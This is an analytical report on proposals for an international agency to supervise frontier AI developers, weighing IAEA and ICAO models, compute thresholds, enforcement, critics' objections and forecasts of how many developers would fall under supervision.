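# The assumptions behind proposals for an international frontier AI agency, and how they have held up

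## What would an international frontier AI agency do, and what must be true for it to work?

An international frontier AI agency is a proposed intergovernmental body that would supervise the organisations building the most capable artificial intelligence systems, with power to restrict what they train or release. No body with those powers exists. Company leaders, academics and officials have proposed versions of it since 2023, usually modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which writes common rules for air travel. The "frontier" is the highest capability anyone has reached, and a frontier developer is an organisation training systems at or near it.

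*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) argued against leaving AI to national regulators because its harms cross borders too easily: people in any country can reach a model over the internet, and someone could release a pathogen far from where an AI system helped to design it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) noted that governments also hesitate to regulate their own firms when they see AI as a contest with other states.

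### The agency OpenAI described

On 22 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, their term for AI well beyond human level. Any effort above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would answer to an international authority. That authority could inspect systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. It could also limit how widely developers deployed their systems and set security requirements.

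The three authors thought that tracking computing power and energy use would make this workable. Companies could first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose it before an international body took over. Work below the threshold, including open-source projects, would not need licences or audits. They also suggested a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability, backed by the new organisation. They proposed no penalty for developers or governments that broke the rules.

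All this takes up a few paragraphs and doesn't specify what kind of organisation the agency would be. The comparison with the IAEA answers that question less fully than it seems to.

### Inspecting sites or auditing governments

The IAEA compares what states declare with what its inspectors find. By its own account, inspectors check a plant's operating records against the state's reports, verify the stock of nuclear material, take environmental samples and install tamper-proof seals and cameras. An extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, lets them look for undeclared material, in most cases on 24 hours' notice. ICAO audits the laws, resources and other capacities with which its 193 member states oversee their own aviation, but it never inspects an airline or an airport. It calls applying its standards a ["sovereign regulatory responsibility"]. Pressure to comply comes from other states.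 As Trager and colleagues explained, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that country's oversight below ICAO standards.

Trager and colleagues modeled their proposal on aviation oversight. Their International AI Organization would certify countries and leave national regulators to oversee firms, which would ease the fear that foreign inspectors might steal trade secrets. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods that embody AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling them chips. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still supports this model, citing ICAO and its maritime counterpart as systems that combine common standards with audits and incident investigations.

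The nuclear precedent is weakest for inspecting countries that already have the technology, and a frontier AI agency would have to start with those countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to accept IAEA safeguards. They have volunteered selected civilian facilities, according to the Arms Control Association. In September 2022 the IAEA counted 181 states with comprehensive agreements and five with voluntary ones. Full inspection therefore falls on countries that have renounced nuclear weapons.

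### Measuring a training run

Either kind of agency has to know which projects its rules cover. Most proposals rely on training compute to determine this, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation such as one multiplication. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or training run.

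Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, gave the basic formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × running time × share of peak speed achieved

Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Meta trained it on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and Erben and colleagues put the share achieved in practice at between 20 and 60 per cent. Assume 40 per cent and a run of 67 days, or 5.8 million seconds:

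16,384 × 10¹⁵ × 5,800,000 × 0.4 ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That matches the total which Erben and colleagues reached by another route, from the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

The European Union's AI Act already sets a threshold of this kind. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as potentially posing "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. On the assumptions above, Meta's cluster would pass that threshold in about 18 days. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need three days, and one of 2,048 chips would need 141. Erben and colleagues thought training runs were unlikely ever to last more than a year, and some 800 chips could reach the threshold in that time. The choice of threshold therefore also determines the smallest data centre that an inspector has to worry about. Raising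 it to 10²⁶ FLOP would raise the minimum to about 8,000 chips.

Training compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company that owns the chips may be able to confirm the figure without learning anything about the model's design. The figure is still an approximation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what to include and accept estimates within 30 per cent. One important exclusion concerns distillation, in which a provider trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The provider does not have to count the compute that went into the stronger model.

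### Where each step could fail

Given the measure, we can follow the agency's work from the threshold to the response to a breach and ask what would make it fail at each step.

The agency would first set a compute threshold to decide which models to supervise. As methods improve, the same amount of compute produces more capable models, and the OpenAI authors observed that the cost of building superintelligence falls each year. A fixed threshold would therefore eventually miss dangerous models, while a lower one would give the agency more developers to supervise. Erben and colleagues recommended using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. That keeps the workload manageable but leaves models unsupervised once they are no longer among the most advanced. Under any version, inspectors need a list of developers short enough to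 work through, so the agency depends on the premise that *frontier developers are few and identifiable*. Inspectors could not keep up with several hundred developers, or supervise even a handful they didn't know about.

Next, the agency has to find every effort above the threshold, including those that nobody reports. Erben and colleagues distinguished checking the compute that developers declare from making sure that no run goes undeclared. The IAEA has both tasks too, and finding undeclared activity is harder even with uranium. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) recounted how whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme and inspectors confirmed the violation afterwards. For AI, Erben and colleagues discussed protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

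An agency can monitor computing clusters only if the hardware is traceable. Chips are easier to trace than data or algorithms because only one owner can hold a given chip at a time. But if a developer could reach the frontier with smuggled chips, chips from a supplier outside the regime, or many small sites that each look innocent, the agency would be inspecting only those who had chosen to be inspected. The proposal therefore needs a second premise, that *governments can control computing power*, at least well enough to know who holds large amounts of it and to cut off those who refuse the rules.

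An inspection or audit can confirm that a training run used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that shows only how large the run was, not what the model can do. Testing the model's capabilities requires access to it, sometimes including its internal workings, and governments may fear that this access will reveal secrets to a rival. Ho and colleagues expected this fear to be strongest in agreements that bind states' own AI development, where each side also suspects the other of cheating. Inspectors also need the host government's consent to enter.

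Then the agency restricts deployment. It might order a developer to withhold a model, or to offer it only to approved customers. The order works only while that developer controls who gets the capability. Capabilities can spread from their first developer to other actors, which is called diffusion (as distinct from adoption, which is how widely people use them). This can happen because a rival works out the method, because someone steals or distils the model, or because the developer publishes the trained parameters. Meta published the parameters of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it, and Meta cannot recall the copies.

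An escape is hard to reverse because running a model takes far less compute than training it. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, the fragment of a word that a language model reads or writes. Training Llama 3.1 405B therefore took about as much compute as reading or writing 47 trillion tokens with the finished model. An organisation that could never have paid to train the model can afford to use it extensively. So the agency also needs *capabilities to spread slowly* enough for testing and restriction to come first.

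The OpenAI proposal did not cover how to respond to a breach. The IAEA cannot punish violations itself. It reports them to the United Nations Security Council, and what follows depends on the major powers. The Council's sanctions on Iran led to negotiations and a deal that took effect in 2016, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018. Wasil compared this with the case of Syria and the chemical weapons inspectorate, which has a similar design. The inspectorate suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but stricter measures failed in the Security Council, where Syria's ally Russia holds a veto. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) infers that an "IAEA for AI" would also depend on its members' consent.

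The aviation route relies on market access instead of the Security Council for enforcement, and for most countries that may well be enough. A government that wants access to the American or European market has a strong reason to seek certification. Losing that access is a much weaker threat to a country with a large market and frontier developers of its own. If the United States or China stayed outside, the agency would lack access to some of the most important developers, and every other member would have a reason to reconsider its own restraint. The last premise is that *the United States and China will eventually take part*.

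### Not every function needs all four

"Agency" covers several different jobs, and they lean on these premises to very different degrees.

| Function | Few, identifiable developers | Controllable compute | Slow diffusion | United States and China taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the growth of frontier capability | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Inspection and restriction of developers | Needed | Needed | Needed for restriction, less for inspection | Needed |
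| Common standards applied by states | Helpful | Helpful | Partly needed | Not needed at the start |
| Scientific advice | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Helpful |

A cap depends on the strictest conditions. While the leaders slow down, anyone outside the agreement gains on them. One large undeclared project is enough to make the cap fail, and so is rapid diffusion to developers the agency does not cover. Inspection requires a little less, because knowing what the largest developers are doing has some value even when last year's capabilities have already spread.

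Standard-setting modelled on ICAO shifts much of the burden to national regulators, who have to find the firms in their own territory. It can also start small. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggested in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could found the organisation and use their trade rules to draw the others in. Diffusion still matters, because a standard for releasing models does little about a model that is already on thousands of private machines.

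An advisory panel needs almost none of these conditions. Ho and colleagues described a Commission on Frontier AI, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which would assess the evidence and leave policy to governments. The obstacles they foresaw were limited research on advanced AI and political interference in the findings, neither of which involves detecting hidden data centres. American and Chinese scientists would make such a panel more credible, but it could publish without them.

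Judging each premise simply true or false would be too crude, because a premise can also hold in a narrower form that supports a narrower agency. Control of compute, for instance, might reveal the largest training runs but not smaller ones. An inspectorate could work with that, provided dangerous capabilities appeared first in the largest runs and remained confined to them long enough for someone to act.

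## Which assumptions did the authors state, and what did critics say at the time?

Most of the people who proposed an agency in 2023 and 2024 suspected that their premises might hold only for a while, and several said so in writing. In OpenAI's statement, an early example, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever explained why their company was building a technology they considered so dangerous. One reason was that they saw little hope of stopping it, because superintelligence became cheaper to build each year and a growing number of organisations were trying to build it. They thought even a global surveillance regime might not be enough to stop it.

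A few paragraphs earlier, the three authors had suggested that tracking computing power and energy use could make an inspectorate workable. Falling costs and growing numbers of projects weaken that suggestion too, because inspectors would have more to find and each project would be easier to hide. The authors used these trends to argue against a ban but never discussed what the trends meant for the agency.

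### Four longer plans

Longer proposals followed within months. In July 2023, Ho and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities described four possible bodies. One was an advisory commission. A governance organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would build or buy advanced systems and share them with countries that lacked them. A joint safety project would give researchers computing power and access to leading models.

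In August Trager and colleagues outlined what a country might have to do to be certified by their International AI Organization. It would license, for example, models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Under these example thresholds, a data centre too small to need a licence could still train a model that needed one. At the speeds assumed earlier for Meta's cluster, 1,000 H100 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and 100 chips would reach it in about 290. Trager and colleagues anticipated a related way to avoid the rules, in which a developer splits one training run among several providers. They wanted data centres to report customers who train frontier models, but only licensed data centres would have to do so.

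Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing that a single, highly secure international facility have a monopoly on advanced AI. OpenAI has defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Member states would forbid everyone else to train models above a computing threshold, and cloud-computing companies would enforce the ban on their own customers. The paper suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

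Belfield (2024) set out the fullest version of the nuclear model in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. National rules would come first, and an International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor them. A "Secure Chips Agreement", named by analogy with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would deny advanced chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant. Finally, the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training runs with companies.

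These authors stated some premises outright, hedged others and left a few unsaid. "Against" marks a passage that contradicts the premise.

| Proposal | Few, identifiable developers | Controllable compute | Slow diffusion | United States and China taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Against: "the number of actors building it is rapidly increasing" | Hedged: tracking compute would "give us some hope" | Against: "the cost to build it decreases each year" | Unsaid: mentions only "major governments around the world" |
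| Ho and colleagues, July 2023 | Mostly unsaid: "high barriers to development/utilization" | Hedged: "may make it easier to track significant AI efforts" | Against: year-old frontier models are "both outdated and widely available" | Hedged: monitoring across geopolitical divides is "highly difficult" |
| Trager and colleagues, August 2023 | Hedged: few private actors, "at least so far" (p. 20) | Hedged: "may be the easiest to control internationally" (p. 20) | Against: "actors in many states will gain access" (p. 1) | Hedged: both will probably build regulators (p. 34), but interests diverge (p. 33) |
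| Hausenloy and colleagues, October 2023 | Stated: "a handful of U.S.-based AI companies" | Stated: "an effective lever for centralized intervention" | Hedged: "accessibility will increase" | Hedged: both "could" champion the project |
| Belfield, September 2024 | Stated: "5-10 of the biggest companies in the world" | Stated: "concentrated supply chains" | Stated for training: "out of reach for almost any company in the world" | Against: "an IAIA composed of US allies, without China" |

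The assumption that AI capabilities would spread slowly had the least support. Trager and colleagues expected dangerous capabilities to reach many countries and thought determined states could already steal AI systems. They wanted controls before and during training because a trained model is hard to contain.

The authors were much more confident about compute. Of the three inputs to AI (algorithms, data and compute), Trager and colleagues judged compute the easiest to control because two owners cannot hold the same chip. Hausenloy and colleagues called compute "easily detectable and already monitored", yet they also noted that most companies anywhere could buy H100 chips and that nobody tracked the sales. These statements can both be true, because a cloud company knows how much computing its customers use, but no supplier monitors a developer that owns its chips. The ban would therefore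 reach developers that rent chips first. Reaching those that own chips would require the chip registry and export controls that Hausenloy and colleagues left for a later stage.

### Why falling costs did not change the designs

All five proposals acknowledged in some form that the same capability would become cheaper to build, but they all kept computing power as the thing to monitor.

Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years. They nevertheless placed widespread access to dangerous systems "in the longer term", and suggested that governments might explore controls on AI's inputs if that happened. By then, a developer would need far fewer chips, so controls on chips would be less effective.

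Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that a compute threshold "may become unviable" as advanced models become smaller and cheaper, and they proposed lowering it over time. A lower threshold would keep dangerous models within the ban, but it would also cover more developers and so weaken the assumption that there are few to watch.

Belfield instead expected the threshold to rise. He took 10²⁶ FLOP as the emerging standard, a hundred times the figure in the 2023 proposals, and noted that governments intended to raise it so that it would cover only a small number of frontier systems. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted to stop anyone outside MAGIC from reaching a dangerous capability, so their threshold had to fall as that capability came to require less compute, while Belfield's rose with the frontier because he wanted governments to check the largest new systems. He estimated that training GPT-4,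 OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 20 times MAGIC's limit and a fifth of his own.

Belfield thought a rising threshold would be enough because the most capable models would be among the most expensive. That followed from his "key assumption" that performance would keep improving reliably with compute. GPT-4 had used 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, and he thought another jump of that size was possible by 2030. A training run that large would take tens of millions of H100-class chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. It would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than any start-up, university or open-source group could raise.

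He acknowledged that his institutions would be "much less motivating" if returns to scale failed, if developers could not concentrate enough electricity in one place, or if algorithms or training across scattered sites improved a great deal. Even if the assumption holds, an agency can use it only to predict where new capabilities will appear. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could help someone make a pathogen, it could still do so after the frontier had moved on and the cost of training a similar model had fallen.

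Some doubts did change the designs. Ho and colleagues suggested that experts could use the Collaborative's systems to repair security holes in critical infrastructure and to study threats before others could build them. They thought this would be especially useful if falling costs let more people train dangerous models, and it is the only part of the 2023 proposals designed for that situation. But they warned that systems powerful enough for defence could also be misused.

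Doubts about the great powers had a larger effect. Trager and colleagues considered requiring certified countries to restrict trade with uncertified ones, so that enforcement would happen by default. They warned that if a few key markets then left, others could follow, weakening or even ending the agreement. Belfield went further and planned for an agency without China. He expected that China would not join because of general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese anger at American chip controls, and allied fears of Chinese espionage. He also saw the chip controls as a way to draw other countries in.

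### The objections of 2023

Critics attacked the nuclear model within weeks of OpenAI's statement. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London policy institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) considered the IAEA extraordinarily successful but argued that its success depends on physical materials. Nuclear weapons require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect even tiny traces of either. AI, by contrast, is software with uses in every part of society, and open-source releases make it even harder to contain. Afina and Lewis accepted that training can take heavy investment and supercomputers, but they did not consider whether inspectors could monitor the supercomputers instead.

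*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collected other critics' objections to the nuclear comparison. Stewart stressed in 2023 that AI is digital and difficult to detect. Stewart and Sepasspour pointed to the large role of companies and other non-state actors in developing it. Sepasspour and Kaushik objected that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is useful across the economy. Sepasspour also thought AI's development was too fast and uncertain for the comparison to work.

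Trager and colleagues agreed that private firms led in AI, where American firms invested about $47 billion in 2022, against roughly $3 billion from the US government. But they saw this as a reason to start with civilian AI and to copy aviation, where national authorities already supervise private companies under common rules. The objection is therefore stronger against an agency modelled on the IAEA than against one modelled on ICAO. It still applies to the ICAO model, because certification works only if governments are willing to restrain their own leading firms. Trager and colleagues themselves feared that states would weaken their rules to give those firms an advantage.

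The critics also doubted that governments would agree on the danger. Fear of nuclear war, based on what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, helped create the IAEA. In June 2023 Afina and Lewis saw "no hard scientific evidence" of a comparable risk from AI, and thought talk of catastrophe drew attention from existing harms. They preferred something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with audits, risk assessments and a staged launch for each product. Internationally, they suggested a scientific panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or a larger role for the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises its rules on radio frequencies.

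Staged launches would deal with the products companies sell, including those that need little compute to train. But a national regulator can hold back only the models that developers submit to it. If someone publishes a dangerous model in another country, the regulator faces the same containment problem that Afina and Lewis raised against the nuclear approach.

### How far Belfield's reply reaches

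Belfield answered the point about intangible software by separating the trained model, which is intangible, from the process of training it. Training requires expensive equipment and a great deal of energy, which governments can monitor much as they monitor the enrichment of uranium in centrifuges. He argued that AI hardware is even easier to monitor. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that coordinates nuclear exports, controls goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the production of AI chips depend on one to three companies.

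This answer is convincing for training, provided that frontier runs stay as large as Belfield expected. A 5-gigawatt data centre is hard to hide, but inspectors still have to find out what its chips are doing. One method Belfield described sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late response suggests that the chip may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. This protects trade secrets, but it is much weaker evidence than a trace of enriched uranium, which also remains after enrichment has stopped.

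The reply does not address what happens after training. Each nuclear weapon needs its own fissile material, but a trained model can be copied without being trained again, so anyone who steals a model's parameters, or downloads published ones, avoids the stage that Belfield wanted to control. He took theft seriously, and his plan would raise security requirements over time. Citing a scale of five security levels from the research institute RAND, he wrote that no AI company had reached the third, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Until companies met the plan's requirements, the agency would be approving training runs whose results a capable state could steal.

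A compute threshold can also miss further work on a finished model, because the developer doing that work may never come near the threshold. Trager and colleagues pointed out that systems built on top of existing large models can transform what those models can do, and concluded that such systems need regulation too.

Belfield also addressed the disagreement about risk. He saw remarkable agreement among the most important governments that frontier AI could threaten national security, and expected tests by government AI safety institutes to replace speculation with evidence. Tests may well settle what a given model can do, but governments may still not cooperate, because a state that considers a technology vital to its security may race to develop it. The American chip controls, on which Belfield hoped to build, came partly from concern about what China would do with advanced AI.

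### What the nuclear comparison can support

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that researchers often use the comparison in ways that don't require "the close similarity that direct policy transfer would demand". They use it to describe rivalry between states, to warn about policies that failed, and to make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. Because Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, her review can't show how many researchers reject the comparison.

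Her distinction helps to sort the claims people make for an "IAEA for AI". The IAEA's history is good evidence that governments sometimes accept intrusive inspections. It does not show that inspecting data centres would contain AI, even though inspecting reactors has helped to contain nuclear weapons. That would follow only if controlling data centres restricted AI in much the same way as controlling reactors restricts nuclear weapons, and the similarity is much closer for making a frontier model than for copying one.

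The IAEA's history also suggests that such a body might develop slowly. Belfield noted that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came 13 years after its founding, and he presented this as a reason for patience. He also expected a new generation of frontier models every one to two years, so if an AI agency took as long as the IAEA, at least six generations would arrive before it had settled how to inspect them.

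The Manhattan Project was less secure than Hausenloy and colleagues assumed. They cited the project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as proof that a well-protected programme can keep its secrets, but Hatz cited research by Toby Ord that documents how Soviet spies undermined its security. Ord concluded that even with protection as strict as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, key ideas about AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. MAGIC would be especially exposed to such leaks because it would gather the most valuable research in one facility.

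The clearest warning from the nuclear comparison concerns participation. Hatz reported Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. An earlier American plan for international control, the Baruch Plan, had failed partly because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues considered a broad agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of what would keep them all safe.

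Trager and colleagues had noticed part of this problem in 2023. Nuclear-weapon states agree that other countries should not acquire the bomb, which makes the IAEA easier to govern, whereas the leading powers' interests in regulating AI partly conflict. But they found that the five permanent members of the Security Council share some interests, including preventing global catastrophes and keeping smaller actors from gaining the means to threaten them, for instance through openly published models. An agreement to keep dangerous models from smaller actors would do little to restrain the United States and China. Preventing catastrophes could justify restraining them too, but only if both governments accepted that their own systems might cause one.

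## How many developers would an agency have to supervise?

An agency would have to supervise somewhere between five and several dozen developers, depending on where it sets the threshold for supervision. If the threshold is a fixed amount of training compute, more models cross it every year, because developers keep training with more compute. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, the compute used in the largest training run grows tenfold about every 17 months.

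A relative threshold moves with the frontier. An agency might supervise every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Or it could use rank. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released.

### The 2025 forecast

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of how the two kinds of threshold would behave. It bases the estimate on the total supply of compute, which Kumar and Manning thought was easier to predict than the number of models.

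They assumed that compute for all AI work would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They allocated 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The largest run each year usually took between 5 and 50 per cent of that training compute. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models in each size band received about ten times as much compute in total as models a tenth of their size. On that pattern, models within a factor of ten of the largest run get about 90 per cent of the training compute. They then drew models at random within each band until its compute ran out, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

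The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

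The first two rows are running totals, so they include old models that developers may have withdrawn. The number of new models to examine each year grows more slowly than these totals. Subtracting each year's median from the next year's gives about 32 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028. With the relative threshold, there are about 15 in both years.

That steadiness looks like an argument for relative thresholds, but it follows largely from how Kumar and Manning built the forecast. The number of models in the top band is roughly:

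band's share of training compute ÷ (largest run's share × average size of a model in the band, relative to the largest run)

If the largest run takes 16 per cent of training compute, and the average model in the band is 0.4 times its size, the result is 0.9 ÷ (0.16 × 0.4), or about 14 models. Growth in total compute does not change this number, which depends on how evenly developers share the compute. If the largest run took only 5 per cent, the same formula would give 45 models, and at 50 per cent it would give four or five.

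Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) arrived at a similarly wide range by another method. In its median scenario for 2030, 11 models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. That number falls to three if only one or two developers can sustain the investment, and rises to 56 if investment booms and spreads across many developers. An agency that set its threshold relative to the largest run could still manage three or 11 models a year, but it couldn't be sure the number would stay that low.

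### How the forecast has done so far

Kumar and Manning tested their method on data from 2020 to 2023 and found that every observed count fell within their intervals. They called this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years.

A list that Epoch AI compiled in June 2025 is a better test. It has 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP, close to 34, the midpoint between the forecast's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. However, Epoch could not rule out another 22 models, and the comparison covers only the first months of a four-year forecast. Two models on the list have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, against a median forecast of seven by the end of the year. Eight others have no numerical estimate, so the true number above 10²⁶ FLOP may be higher.

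Epoch projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Both projections rely on Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they used independent data.

Some later evidence suggests that the forecast is too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reported that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve its products and half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute went into the models it released, well below the 40 per cent that Kumar and Manning assumed for the industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, whereas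 Epoch's median projection is for the number to grow by 18 per cent a year.

The database is also biased in the other direction, because it misses models that are never announced and many smaller ones. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 met its criteria for notability. These omissions matter less near the frontier than at low thresholds, like the 10²⁴ FLOP that Trager and colleagues and Hausenloy and colleagues suggested in 2023. By the end of that year, 19 notable models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP, and only four of them had passed 10²⁵.

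The exact total for 2028 is therefore very uncertain, but the number of models is clearly rising. Even Epoch's conservative scenario has 61 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030.

### From models to developers

Inspectors would supervise organisations, and there are far fewer organisations than models. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 developers. Seven were American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection) and three Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu). The other two were Mistral, from France, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic developed 19 of the models.

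At the same ratio of nearly three models per developer, 165 models would mean 60 developers. That is probably too many, because established companies add new models every year, which should raise the ratio. But the count could also go up, because rules may apply to companies that modify someone else's model. Kumar and Manning noted this but left those companies out.

A relative threshold shortens the list sharply. The largest training run on it was for xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Six of the models with numerical estimates used at least a tenth of that, and they came from five developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The eight models without estimates all came from Google or OpenAI, so including them would not add any developers.

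An agency could easily supervise five developers, but a relative threshold can exclude a developer because a competitor used more compute. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4.5. If xAI had trained Grok-3 with 50% more compute, GPT-4.5 would have fallen below the threshold without becoming any less capable.

A list based on compute would also have left out some of the strongest competition. It would have included Aramco but not DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that trained its models comparatively cheaply and made none of the 33 models. Yet in February 2025, according to Stanford HAI, DeepSeek's R1 model scored 1,400 on Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. The best American model scored 1,405.

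### Who is at or near the frontier in late 2026

Capability rankings give a more useful list. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that evaluates models, combines nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. When the company introduced version 5 in October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google came next. Google took the lead in November with a score of 59, according to *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Anthropic then overtook it with 65, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (PYMNTS).

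The table combines these scores with Arena's rankings, which the Chinese news site IT之家 publishes every week in its *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The Arena places are for 23 to 29 November unless the table gives another date. "Web" refers to Arena's separate ranking for building websites and other user interfaces.

| Developer | Country | Standing of its models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Index 65; Arena 5th overall, 1st for web |
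| Google | United States | Index 59; Arena 1st overall |
| OpenAI | United States | Index 57 (GPT-6 Astra); Arena 6th for web |
| Meta | United States | Index 50; Arena 4th overall |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | United States | Arena 29th for web; ahead of Google's best model on knowledge work |
| Thinking Machines Lab | United States | Arena 28th for web |
| Moonshot | China | Index 46; Arena 22nd overall, 17th for web |
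| Alibaba | China | Arena 26th overall, 9th for web |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | Arena 30th overall (16–22 November) |
| DeepSeek | China | Index 32 (a low-cost model); Arena 22nd for web |
| Baidu | China | Arena 18th for web (9–15 November) |
| Tencent | China | Arena 26th for web |
| Xiaomi | China | Arena 30th for web |

Arena ranks models rather than companies, which makes the Chinese developers look further behind than they are. Google, Meta and Anthropic filled all top ten places overall, partly because each had several versions in the ranking. But the gap in scores is much smaller, with Google's leading model at 1,527 points and Moonshot's best at 1,488. Arena's scale resembles the Elo ratings used in chess, and under the usual Elo formula a 39-point lead means voters would prefer Google's model about 56 per cent of the time.

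On the Intelligence Index, Moonshot was 19 points behind Anthropic, a large gap when the best score is 65. But on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which ranks models on work tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1,856 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1,866, each with a margin of error of more than 25 points.

These results don't establish how close the Chinese developers are on the abilities an agency would worry about. Arena measures what users like, and Stanford HAI cited research suggesting that some developers do well there partly by adapting their models to the site. The Intelligence Index is probably the better guide to dangerous capabilities, since 60 per cent of it now rests on private tests or held-out answers that developers can't easily train for. It puts three companies at the frontier, with Meta and Moonshot the nearest of the others it scored. A cautious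 agency would still want all 13 developers on its list, and probably ByteDance as well, which does best in image and video generation.

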